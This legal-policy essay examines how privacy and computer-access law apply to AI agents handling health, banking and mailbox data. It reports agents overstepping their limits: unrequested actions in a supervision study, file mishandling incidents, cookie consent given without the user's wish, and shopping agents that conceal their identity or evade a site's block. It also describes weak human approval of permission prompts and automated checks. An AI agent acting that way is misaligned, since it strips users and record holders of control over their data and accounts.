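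The objection is strongest for always-on agents such as dots, which look for things to do. It is weaker for a bounded task like the knee claim, where a provider could ask for consent after the user gives the instruction and before the agent opens any records. The agent would show her the kinds of data it expects to read and where it would send them, and ask again if the plan changed materially. The AEPD recommends a similar approach for organisations, in which people set their consent by category of data, processing and recipient, with lists of permitted and forbidden operations. Jenkins and colleagues discuss agents that learn what a user wants and ask only when they deviate from what is expected, but regard the threshold for asking as an open question.

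### Informed consent when the agent picks the recipients

When the woman in Madrid gives her instruction, neither she nor the provider knows which specialist will receive her diagnosis. The EDPB's guidelines on consent list what a person needs to know for her consent to be informed, including the controller's identity, the purpose, the type of data and the right to withdraw. Any other controllers that will rely on the same consent must also be named, though processors don't have to be.

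Her consent can therefore be informed even though nobody has chosen the specialist yet. The specialist and the insurer will not rely on the consent she gave the agent provider, because each needs its own legal ground. But the provider still has separate transparency duties. The AEPD says that when an agent brings in recipients beyond those originally foreseen, the controller must tell people who they are. HIPAA is less strict and allows an authorisation to describe recipients as a class.

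A provider could meet these duties by naming the specialist just before the agent books, since Dots are already supposed to ask before making a booking. But by then the agent may have searched several directories for surgeons who treat torn ligaments, and each search has disclosed something. Asking at that point can still prevent an unwanted charge or appointment, but it can be too late to keep her diagnosis private.

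### Free consent when the service needs health data

A user's consent can still be freely given under the GDPR when an agent needs her medical data to file a medical claim, because Article 7(4) concerns data the service does not need. The EDPB gives the example of a company that makes ski goggles to a customer's prescription. The company needs the customer's explicit consent to use the prescription, and it may refuse to make the goggles if the customer does not consent.

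The ICO, applying United Kingdom law, is more cautious about agents. It expects explicit consent to be difficult unless people have a genuine choice, for instance because the agent works adequately without sensitive data and only becomes more personalised with it. The two positions are compatible if one distinguishes a single task from the whole service. A provider can decline to file the insurance claim if the user withholds her scan, but it should still let her use the agent for other tasks, such as booking a train. If she shares the scan but refuses long-term memory or model training, the provider should still file the claim. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice required that people be able to refuse individual processing operations that are not necessary for the contract without giving up the whole service.

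Broad scopes make this hard. If the only way to share the referral is to open the whole mailbox, the service is in effect conditional on access to much irrelevant data. *OAuthHub* (2026) tested how people respond to such requests from ordinary apps. More than 90% of participants understood that the standard connection screens for Zoom, Uber and Notability would give full access to the relevant data. Over 40% were more likely to refuse those requests, and participants accepted narrower requests more readily. People who approve a broad scope may understand it but have no narrower option.

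### How people respond to permission prompts

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 casts doubt on whether permission prompts solve several of these problems, even though they appear while the agent is working and concern a specific action. Much of that evidence comes from programmers.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason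 to be careful because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using the results to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. Even so, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a high failure rate.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study of 113 Americans from outside the software industry. In August 2026, they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second saw only the actions that a model had flagged, which included all seven that went too far. A third wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

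| | Approve every action | Model flags some actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Agent read the user's bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 49% |
| Agent read the user's private messages | 35% | 43% | 54% |

The group that set standing rules had the weakest protection, although such rules look like the closest thing to advance consent. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Like the other groups, they still reported a strong sense of control. Yan assigned some members of this group later and not at random, and no real data was at stake, so the gap between groups is less certain than the general tendency to approve.

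People also misjudge what an agent needs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. Participants first picked the data they thought each task required, then decided what to share. Some requests were for data the task did not need, and the researchers warned participants that this could happen. When participants wrongly believed such data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. They also gave "always share" permission for 49% of health and fitness requests but only 22% of finance requests, although the GDPR gives extra protection to health data and not to bank data.

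Two less direct studies point the same way:

- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched to automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.
- An Anthropic usage study covered by The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* found that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that people grant the agent more autonomy as they gain experience.

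When a user hurries through hundreds of approval requests, the clicks are poor evidence of an informed choice. The EDPB called a similar problem with cookie banners "click fatigue" and made controllers responsible for solving it. A provider that relies on such clicks to prove explicit consent is therefore in a weak position.

Asking for consent once for a whole task, including the data it uses, may work better than asking at every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They evidently read the plans, though they probably reject them because the approach is wrong and not because of privacy.

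The industry is moving towards fewer prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its automated check would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment, so it may well be safer than a tired person answering prompts. But the check's approval is not the user's consent. If the agent opens her patient portal without asking, any consent must come from something she agreed to earlier.

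### Agents that accept terms and cookies for their users

An agent booking an appointment with a medical specialist will encounter cookie banners, terms of service and perhaps a checkbox for consenting to the use of health data. It can click through all of them, but whether a click binds the user depends on whether it forms a contract or gives consent to data processing.

Contract law is fairly permissive about agreements made by software agents. Every US state except New York has enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whose section 14 allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed their actions. The other side must still show that the agent's act counts as the user's own. This is easy if the user told the agent to make the booking, and harder if the agent signed her up for something unrelated. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) therefore goes slightly too far in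 interpreting the section to mean that people are bound by terms their agents accept without their knowledge. Australia's Electronic Transactions Act likewise prevents a contract from being invalid only because no person reviewed an automated system's actions. In the EU, member states must allow electronic contracts, but national law mostly determines whether an agent's act binds its user.

Under the GDPR, consent to data processing must indicate the individual's own wishes. If a user tells her agent to refuse all optional cookies, the agent is passing on a decision she has made. If the agent has no such instruction and clicks "accept all" because the banner is blocking a booking page, she has expressed no wish about cookies. The website also has a problem, because it must prove consent and may not know that software clicked the button. Explicit consent to the use of health data is even harder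 to obtain through an agent.

The AEPD recommends that organisations not let agents consent automatically without some form of control. It says an agent might consent on a user's behalf by mistake, because of an attack, or in exchange for access to a service such as a news site. As one safeguard, it suggests hiding the user's identity behind one-time tokens so that the agent's consent cannot take effect against her.

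California lets consumers act through an "authorized agent", but the term means a person or business, not software. An authorized agent can ask a company to disclose, correct or delete the consumer's data, or to stop selling it. The company that runs an AI agent could take on this role with the consumer's permission, and could then use her data only for her requests, verification and fraud prevention. The role does not include consenting on her behalf. The statute lets only a legal guardian, a conservator or someone with power of attorney do that, which excludes software.

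### Machine-readable preferences

Instead of making users click banners, software can send each website a standard signal of the user's choice. The best-known example is Global Privacy Control, a browser setting for asking sites not to sell or share the user's data. California businesses must treat it as a valid opt-out. Kyi and colleagues criticise it because Chrome and Safari do not offer it and because it cannot express finer choices, such as sharing one type of data with one site. From 1 January 2027, a California law will address the first complaint by requiring browsers to include an opt-out signal. However, the signal expresses a refusal, so it cannot supply the explicit consent that an agent provider needs.

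The European Commission proposed a broader system in November 2025 as part of its digital omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. A new Article 88b of the GDPR would have required websites to accept automated signals that give or refuse consent, and browsers to support them. Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*, reports that the member states removed the article from their draft on 18 June 2026. Nineteen digital rights groups want it back, with signals that bind each controller for each purpose. According to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*, they consider the article the only real simplification in the package.

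The position the governments adopted on 21 October still contains no duty for browsers. To reduce banner fatigue, sites would instead have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would need no consent for some cookies, such as those that measure advertising unrelated to a user's profile (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, so Article 88b could return. Germany has had a national scheme for recognised consent-management services since April 2025, but websites are free to ignore it.

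Signals that distinguish between controllers and purposes would suit AI agents. The user could decide once that clinics may receive her scan report and advertisers may not, and her agent could pass that decision on without interpreting each banner. Without a common standard, the agent has to read each site's banner and guess which button matches her wishes.

### Could agents make consent better informed?

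Language models are better than people at reading terms. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that recorded which version of the terms each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the terms screen. An agent could read every clause, dispute some of them, and record which clause it checked before each action. Kadaboina calls such a record proof of adherence, rather than proof that someone clicked "accept". The AEPD also sees agents as useful for checking the changing terms of the online services that an organisation relies on.

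*The Privacy Guardian Agent* (Freiberger, 2026) proposes an agent that makes routine consent choices from a profile of the user and refers risky or unclear ones to the user. The user could later review the agent's reasoning and reverse its choices. Such profiles are technically feasible. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted participants' sharing decisions with 85% accuracy, or 67% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices.

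At 85% accuracy, roughly one decision in seven is still wrong, which is a lot for health data. Kyi and colleagues add that a predictor needs extensive data about the user to protect her data, and that she may not know what it has inferred. People also over-share and click without reading, and a model trained on their past choices could learn those habits as if they were preferences. Freiberger acknowledges that fully automatic tools may hallucinate or make decisions nobody can explain. The company that supplies the agent may also benefit from a particular answer, especially when the request concerns its own use of the data.

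In Europe, the GDPR requires consent to be given through a statement or clear affirmative action by the person concerned, so an agent's prediction of what she would say does not count, however accurate it is. Refusing is much simpler because it does not require valid consent. An agent can therefore decline optional cookies and marketing on its user's behalf with little legal risk. For a request to use her health data, it can summarise the terms, point out anything unusual and leave the decision to her.

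## What a user's consent cannot authorise

A person can consent to the use of her own data, but she cannot consent for the people who write to her. When the woman with the injured knee connects her mailbox, her agent also reads her sister's messages about arthritis without her sister's consent. The woman also cannot always decide who may access the computers that store her records, because those computers belong to record holders, some of whom do not want agents there.

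### The Irish regulator on private messages

Ireland's Data Protection Commission addressed the problem of other people's messages in a statement on 4 December 2026, after several weeks of talks with global technology companies that it did not name. It warned that an agent connected to email or direct messages gains access "on an unprecedented scale" to some of the most private data about a person. People who write to the user probably do not know that she uses an agent, or that it may process what they send.

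Several of the companies had planned to train models on private messages but promised not to after the regulator told them that this would seriously intrude on the private space of users and non-users. The regulator says it will work to ensure that they keep that promise and will take further action where necessary. Its statement makes no exception for users who agree, which makes sense because a user's consent does not cover the people she exchanges messages with.

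The outcome on sensitive data is less complete. The regulator considers connecting agents to services that hold health data a significant risk, but it did not rule out training on such data altogether. It told the companies that any such training must comply fully with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to train on sensitive data, and talks continue.

The statement deals only with training, so it does not settle whether an agent may read the sister's message, store it in memory or pass it to another company's model. The regulator will keep assessing such issues with its European counterparts. In September it already expected more cases about agents, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026).

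Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI* describes the commitments as covering training in Europe, so the users in Sydney and Los Angeles cannot count on them. The regulator also reminded individuals that they can opt out of AI training, but that is little use to the sister, who does not know which company has her messages and may never have had an account with it.

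### Silent parties in EU law

European regulators faced a similar problem when budgeting apps began to read bank accounts. EU payment law lets a licensed company read a customer's account with her permission, but the account also shows who paid her and whom she paid. The EDPB called these people "silent parties" in guidelines adopted in December 2020.

The EDPB accepted that an app may process silent parties' data on the basis of legitimate interest, since it cannot serve its customer otherwise. The silent party's interests and reasonable expectations must not outweigh the app's interest, and the app needs safeguards such as encryption. The app may not reuse the data for another purpose unless EU or national law provides for that. The EDPB also ruled out asking silent parties to consent to such reuse, because the app would have to process their data without a legal ground in order to ask.

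This reasoning applies fairly well to ordinary data in a mailbox. The agent may come across the sister's messages while it looks for the referral, but the provider should not use them to build a profile of her. The comparison is weaker for the content of messages, because a bank entry shows only a name, a date and an amount, while a message can contain anything the sender chose to confide.

Her arthritis is a harder case because legitimate interest does not lift the GDPR's ban on processing health data, and none of the exceptions fits easily. For payment data, the EDPB suggested that companies look for technical ways to leave out silent parties' sensitive data. An agent could similarly search by sender and subject, open only messages that look relevant and avoid storing other people's health data in its memory. However, it may not be able to tell that a message contains health data without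 reading it.

In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine, but only within its powers and capabilities. In practice, this means that the search engine must check a link after someone complains. Agent providers could ask for the same treatment, but the sister cannot complain about something she knows nothing about. The court was stricter in *Russmedia* (2025), where it required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. Neither case concerned private messages, so it remains open whether agent providers would be treated like search engines.

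The GDPR also requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else, normally within a month. The controller is exempt if this would take disproportionate effort, provided that it protects those people in other ways, such as by publishing the notice. Agent providers will probably rely on this exemption. Writing to everyone in a user's mailbox would be a large task, and it would tell them all that she uses an agent.

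### Collecting from someone else in Australia

Australia's Privacy Act requires an organisation to collect personal information from the person it concerns, unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. A provider can plausibly argue that an agent searching for a referral cannot first contact everyone who appears in the search results.

That exception does not remove the separate requirement of consent for health information, which must come from the person the information is about. Unless another exception applies, the provider in Sydney has no clear basis for collecting the sister's account of her arthritis. The provider might argue that the information was unsolicited. The Act requires an organisation that receives unsolicited information to decide within a reasonable period whether it could lawfully have collected it and, if not, generally to destroy or de-identify it. But an organisation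 "solicits" information if it requests a kind of information that includes it. If the agent searches the mailbox for every message mentioning joint pain, the provider has arguably solicited the sister's message. It has a better argument that the message was unsolicited if the agent opened it by accident.

The Act treats information as collected only if the organisation gathers it for inclusion in a record. An agent that read a message and kept nothing might therefore avoid the rules, but the logs described earlier make that unlikely. The provider must also take reasonable steps to tell the sister about the collection, though in some circumstances it may be reasonable to take none.

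To sue for invasion of privacy, the sister would have to show that the invasion was serious and that someone caused it intentionally or recklessly, so an agent's ordinary search is unlikely to qualify. But the right to sue has no small-business exemption and applies against individuals, so the sister could sue a small start-up or even the user herself, whom the rest of the Act does not cover.

### One-party and all-party consent in the United States

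Whether United States law permits access to private messages depends largely on how many people in the conversation consented, and federal law usually requires only one. The Stored Communications Act, which protects messages held by an email service, lets a user authorise access to messages that she sent or that were meant for her. It also lets the service disclose a message if either the sender or a recipient consents. The Los Angeles user can therefore let her agent search her old mail, including messages from her sister. The federal Wiretap Act, which covers the interception of calls and messages, also requires only one party's consent, unless the purpose of the interception is to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

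About a dozen states require the consent of everyone involved to record or intercept at least some kinds of communication. California's Invasion of Privacy Act, for example, forbids anyone to record a confidential conversation, or to read a message in transit, without the consent of all parties. People can sue for $5,000 per violation without proving any loss.

The legal risk in California depends on when the agent reads a message. An agent that searches delivered mail is probably not intercepting it, because courts generally hold that interception must happen during transmission. An always-on agent that processes each message as it arrives is more likely to be intercepting it. An agent that joins a confidential phone call and records it needs the consent of everyone on the call.

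In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims against Google by people without Gmail accounts, who objected that it scanned their messages to Gmail users for advertising. In the judge's view, sending an email to a Gmail address did not amount to agreeing to the scanning.

An agent provider would probably argue that its software is the recipient's tool, like an answering machine, and that the provider is therefore not an eavesdropper. Courts in California disagree on when that defence works. *Ambriz v. Google* (2025) concerned AI software that helped call centres handle customers' calls. The judge let the callers' case proceed because they alleged that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did. On that reasoning, a provider would be safer if its contracts and systems prevented it from using messages for anything except the user's task.

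### Should correspondents have a say?

Recipients have always been free to show a letter to a spouse, a secretary or a lawyer without asking the sender. Email services also scan messages to block spam and make mailboxes searchable, and few senders object. If every correspondent had to consent, one refusal could stop a person from using an agent on her own mailbox. That would be hardest on people who depend on software to handle their mail, such as blind users.

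An agent provider is very different from a secretary because it may serve millions of users, so it can receive one woman's messages from the mailboxes of her sister, her employer and her friends. If it combined them, it could assemble a detailed profile of someone who has never used its product. She has no settings page where she can object, and people usually send a private message to one chosen reader, not to a company.

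These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The recipient's freedom to get help with her mail justifies letting the agent read a message for her task, but not letting the provider keep the sister's data or use it for its own purposes. The danger of a profile comes from that retention and use. The EDPB drew a similar line for silent parties, and the Irish regulator's commitments on training are consistent with it. Sensitive data remains difficult, because in the EU and Australia even reading the message may lack a clear legal basis.

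### Facebook v. Power Ventures

The US Stored Communications Act permits an email service to disclose a message with the recipient's consent but does not require it to. A record holder may also try to block an agent entirely, even when the customer has authorised it.

The leading case on such a refusal is the Ninth Circuit's *Facebook, Inc. v. Steven Vachani* (2016), usually known as *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and other western states. The case concerned the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" to obtain information.

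Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. In December 2008 it offered $100 to the first hundred people who each brought in a hundred friends. When users clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event, photo or status on their Facebook profiles to promote the offer. More than 60,000 emails went out through Facebook's system as a result. Facebook ordered Power in writing to stop and blocked its internet address. Power switched to other addresses and continued until late January.

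The court found that the users' clicks were arguably sufficient permission at first. After Facebook's letter, Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data, and Facebook, which stored it. The judges compared this to borrowing jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend can lend the key, but the bank can still ban a borrower who arrives with a shotgun.

Under the ruling, breaking a website's terms of use does not in itself violate the CFAA. Nor does bypassing a block on an IP address, since a blocked visitor may not realise that the site meant to exclude them. Power was liable because it knowingly ignored an explicit refusal. The ruling does not require a website to have a good reason for excluding someone, although the bank in the analogy has an excellent reason to keep the borrower out.

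### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon used the Power Ventures ruling against an AI agent when it sued the start-up Perplexity in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can shop on Amazon in the user's own account. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that such agents were not allowed in its store. The main dispute was over disguise, because Comet did not send the label that would have identified the agent and let Amazon block it.

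According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to evade it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) later accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to be transparent and of intruding covertly. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Amazon argued that trespass with code was as unlawful as trespass with a lockpick, and that Perplexity called the legal threats bullying.

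A district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order and heard the appeal in June. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. He added that much depended on finding the right analogy.

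On 4 August the court chose a different one. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for a panel that included Tung and set the injunction aside. The reasoning depends on how Comet works:

1. The browser runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon, as any browser does.
2. The agent takes screenshots of the pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
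3. Those servers send back instructions on how to navigate the site, and the agent carries them out in the browser.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that this means a person or company. The agent could therefore only be a tool, and it was the user who accessed Amazon with it. So Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA or a similar California law.

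The court distinguished Power Ventures because its earlier opinion had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook's computers, and had dealt almost entirely with whether Power had permission. The court was also concerned that, under Amazon's reading of the law, Perplexity's customers might be guilty of helping it commit a crime. Courts interpret ambiguous criminal laws in favour of the accused, so the panel rejected that reading.

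McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it does not overturn *Power Ventures*. The opinion is expressly limited to "access" under these two laws. It leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry to Amazon's servers.

That last reservation matters for agents that run in the cloud. OpenAI's dots use a browser on OpenAI's own computers, so when a dot signs in to a clinic's portal, those computers communicate directly with the clinic's. Power Ventures also connected from its own internet addresses. A clinic that had explicitly refused OpenAI access would therefore have a better argument than Amazon had against Perplexity, although no court has decided this.

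On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the facts about those servers change, the court's August reasoning may not hold.

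The same week, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions of use they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture customers' passwords. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use passwords without seeing them.

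Contract law is less favourable to the user than the CFAA ruling was. The Ninth Circuit noted that its decision does not prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. A user who gives an agent access may therefore breach her contract and lose her account. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could also bring claims against users. He says that people cannot check every website's terms before using ordinary software, but that websites also need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

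Contract also matters in the other two systems. In 2015 the Court of Justice held that EU database law did not stop Ryanair from using its website terms against a company that extracted its flight data. In Australia, banks that follow the ePayments Code can hold a customer liable for losses from unauthorised payments if she contributed to them by sharing her passcode. The Sydney user takes that risk if she lets an agent sign in with her banking password.

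### Rights that oblige record holders to share

A record holder has much less power to refuse access to some records because the law gives the user a right to the data. These rights differ in which records they cover and whether the data can go directly to an agent provider.

| Right | Records covered | Can they go straight to an agent provider? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR access | Any personal data about the user that a controller holds | The controller owes the copy to the user, who can pass it on |
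| GDPR portability | Data she provided, if the controller processes it by automated means under her consent or a contract | Yes, where technically feasible |
| EU payment law | Online payment accounts | Yes, if the provider has a licence |
| Australian Privacy Act access | Personal information that a covered organisation holds | The organisation owes access to the user, who can pass the information on |
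| Consumer Data Right | Mainly banking and energy data | Yes, if the provider is accredited or represents an accredited business |
| HIPAA access | Medical and billing records at clinics and health insurers | Yes, for electronic health records |

The GDPR right to data portability covers only some of the personal data an agent might need. It applies to data that a person "provided", which, according to guidelines the EDPB has endorsed, includes what an organisation observed about her, such as her purchase history, but not the conclusions it drew. The Madrid user's clinic probably processes her records under health-care law and not on the basis of consent, so she would have to rely on her right of access. The controller normally has a month to reply, which is too long for an agent trying to book an appointment today.

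The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further for the largest platforms, which must give users, and third parties the users authorise, continuous and real-time access to data that the users provide or generate. The Act covers Amazon's marketplace, so a European customer can have her purchase history sent to an agent provider, but this does not entitle the agent to place an order for her.

Under the Consumer Data Right, a bank must share a customer's data when the customer gives valid consent, and it cannot charge for the standard data set. It can refuse on limited grounds, for example if it reasonably considers refusal necessary to prevent financial harm or abuse. Parliament extended the scheme in 2024 so that customers could eventually instruct accredited businesses to act for them, such as by making a payment, but only for actions that a minister has declared.

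HIPAA gives a clinic 30 days, with one possible extension, to provide a copy of a patient's records. The clinic may charge a reasonable fee based on its costs and may withhold some material, including psychotherapy notes. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 forbids health-care providers and makers of certified records software from obstructing access to electronic health information. Certified software must let patients connect apps of their choice. In December 2025 the health department proposed stating explicitly that the ban also protects access by automated means, including autonomous AI.

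For the request "sort out my knee treatment", these rights help the agent obtain the scan report and, in some places, the bank balance. The agent still needs the clinic to let it book the specialist and the insurer to let it file the claim.

### The US open-banking rule

The United States has no working equivalent of the Consumer Data Right for bank data, although Congress provided for one in 2010. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers access to their financial data on request. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a detailed rule only in October 2024.

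That rule covered current accounts, credit cards and some payment apps, and required banks to share data free of charge with third parties that a customer had authorised. A third party could use the data only as reasonably necessary to provide the service she had requested, and had to obtain a new authorisation every year. An agent provider in Los Angeles would have gained access to her account subject to these limits.

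Banks sued as soon as the CFPB's open-banking rule came out. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, agreed that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. That October, a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until it finished the rewrite. The Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal in early August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). Until a new rule takes effect, the linked accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic offer depend largely on agreements between banks and data companies.

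The argument is partly about the Dodd-Frank Act's definition of a consumer, which includes "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual. In 2024 the CFPB read this as covering any company a customer authorises through the proper procedure. The banks consider that reading far too broad and would limit it to those with a closer legal duty to the customer, such as trustees. If they are right, the customer could still demand her own data, but her bank would not have to send it to an agent provider.

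*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on charging third parties for data access. Experts expected either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on the fees, according to *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026). Fees could matter more for agents than for budgeting apps because an agent may check an account many times during a task. High fees might push providers back to using customers' passwords.

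### How much power should record holders have to refuse?

Record holders have a serious security argument. A bank or clinic has to tell its customer from a thief, and an agent that looks like the customer makes this harder. If someone tricks the agent into sending money, the bank may have to deal with the loss. Marchand (2026) similarly argues in *Your bank data are being stolen* that compulsory sharing with outside companies increases the risk of identity theft. Amazon also appeals to ordinary business practice. In statements reported by Constantin, it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

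Users can answer that an agent does only what they could do themselves with their own accounts and data. A record holder may also have commercial reasons to refuse. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025, and one of its complaints about Muse is that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. The court thought an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

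The security argument justifies making agents identify themselves, so that a bank can check them, limit them and trace what went wrong, but it does not justify a general power to exclude them. An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so agent providers have little reason to identify their agents unless the law gives them a right of access. Under EU payment law and the Consumer Data Right, the provider must be licensed or accredited and identify itself, and the bank must then admit it unless a specified ground for refusal applies. Online shops in the United States have no such arrangement, which helps to explain why Amazon and Perplexity went to court over how Perplexity's browser identified itself.

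## Purpose limitation and open-ended tasks

Even when an agent provider may lawfully obtain someone's data, privacy law restricts what the provider does with it. Purpose limitation restricts why the provider uses the data, so a provider that collected a scan report to arrange knee treatment may not use it to target advertising. Data minimisation restricts how much data the provider uses. The treatment may require the scan report but not the rest of the medical file. An agent can break one rule while following the other. An agent that reads ten years of records to find one referral breaks data minimisation, even though its purpose is proper. If it reads only the referral but uses it weeks later to choose holiday offers, it breaks purpose limitation.

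### The rules in the three systems

#### European Union

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires a controller to collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later processing incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c), the minimisation rule, requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose.

A new purpose can be different from the old one and still be compatible. Unless the person consents to the new purpose or a specific law allows it, Article 6(4) requires the controller to consider:

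- any link between the two purposes
- the context of the collection, especially the person's relationship with the controller
- the nature of the data, especially whether it is sensitive
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes.

The Court of Justice applied this test in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television company, had copied customer data into a test database to fix a fault. The court saw a concrete link between fixing faults and serving subscribers, so the new use could be compatible with the original purpose. But Digi kept the copy after the tests were finished, which a controller may not do.

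The separate ban on processing health data still applies when a new purpose is compatible with the original one. An agent provider that relies on explicit consent to use a diagnosis for one purpose will normally need new consent to use it for another.

#### Australia

Australian Privacy Principle 6 (APP 6) distinguishes the primary purpose, for which an organisation collected the information, from any secondary purpose. The organisation may use or disclose the information for a secondary purpose if the person consents, or if they would reasonably expect it and the two purposes are related (directly related, if the information is sensitive). Other exceptions apply, for example where a law requires the disclosure. The OAIC judges expectations by what a reasonable and properly informed person would expect, not by what the individual had in mind.

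Australia's closest equivalent to a minimisation rule is APP 3, which allows an organisation to collect only the personal information that is reasonably necessary for its functions or activities. This is looser than the GDPR because necessity is judged against the organisation's business rather than a particular task. A company whose business is running a general-purpose agent can argue that it reasonably needs a great deal of personal information.

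#### United States

California's privacy statute requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of data to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that is compatible with the context in which the data was collected. State regulations tie this standard to the consumer's reasonable expectations, which depend on factors such as her relationship with the business, the type of data, how clearly the business disclosed the purpose, and whether she could tell that other companies were involved. A business needs her consent to go beyond those expectations.

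HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule requires clinics and health insurers to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request no more health information than the purpose calls for. The rule does not apply when a clinic shares records with another provider for treatment, gives them to the patient, or acts under her signed authorisation. The Los Angeles clinic therefore has to limit what it sends when it bills the insurer itself, but if it releases the whole file to the patient and her agent files the claim, HIPAA doesn't stop the agent from attaching all of it.

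The FTC has no general rule on purpose limitation, but it can treat an undisclosed new use of data as unfair or deceptive. It accused General Motors of collecting drivers' location and driving behaviour through a connected-car service and selling the data without clearly telling them. Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, conclude from the resulting settlement that connected services cannot quietly collect and pass on sensitive data for unknown purposes. They also cite the FTC's case over Alexa voice recordings that Amazon kept despite requests to delete them. Both cases depended heavily on what customers had been told, so a company that prominently announces a broad use from the start faces less risk of FTC action.

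### How broadly can a provider define the purpose?

An agent provider could try to satisfy all these rules by stating a very wide purpose, such as "helping you with everyday tasks". The UK's ICO warns that organisations may set purposes so broadly that they cover every operation an agent might perform. It expects them to specify a purpose for each stage of development and use, and says they should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future.

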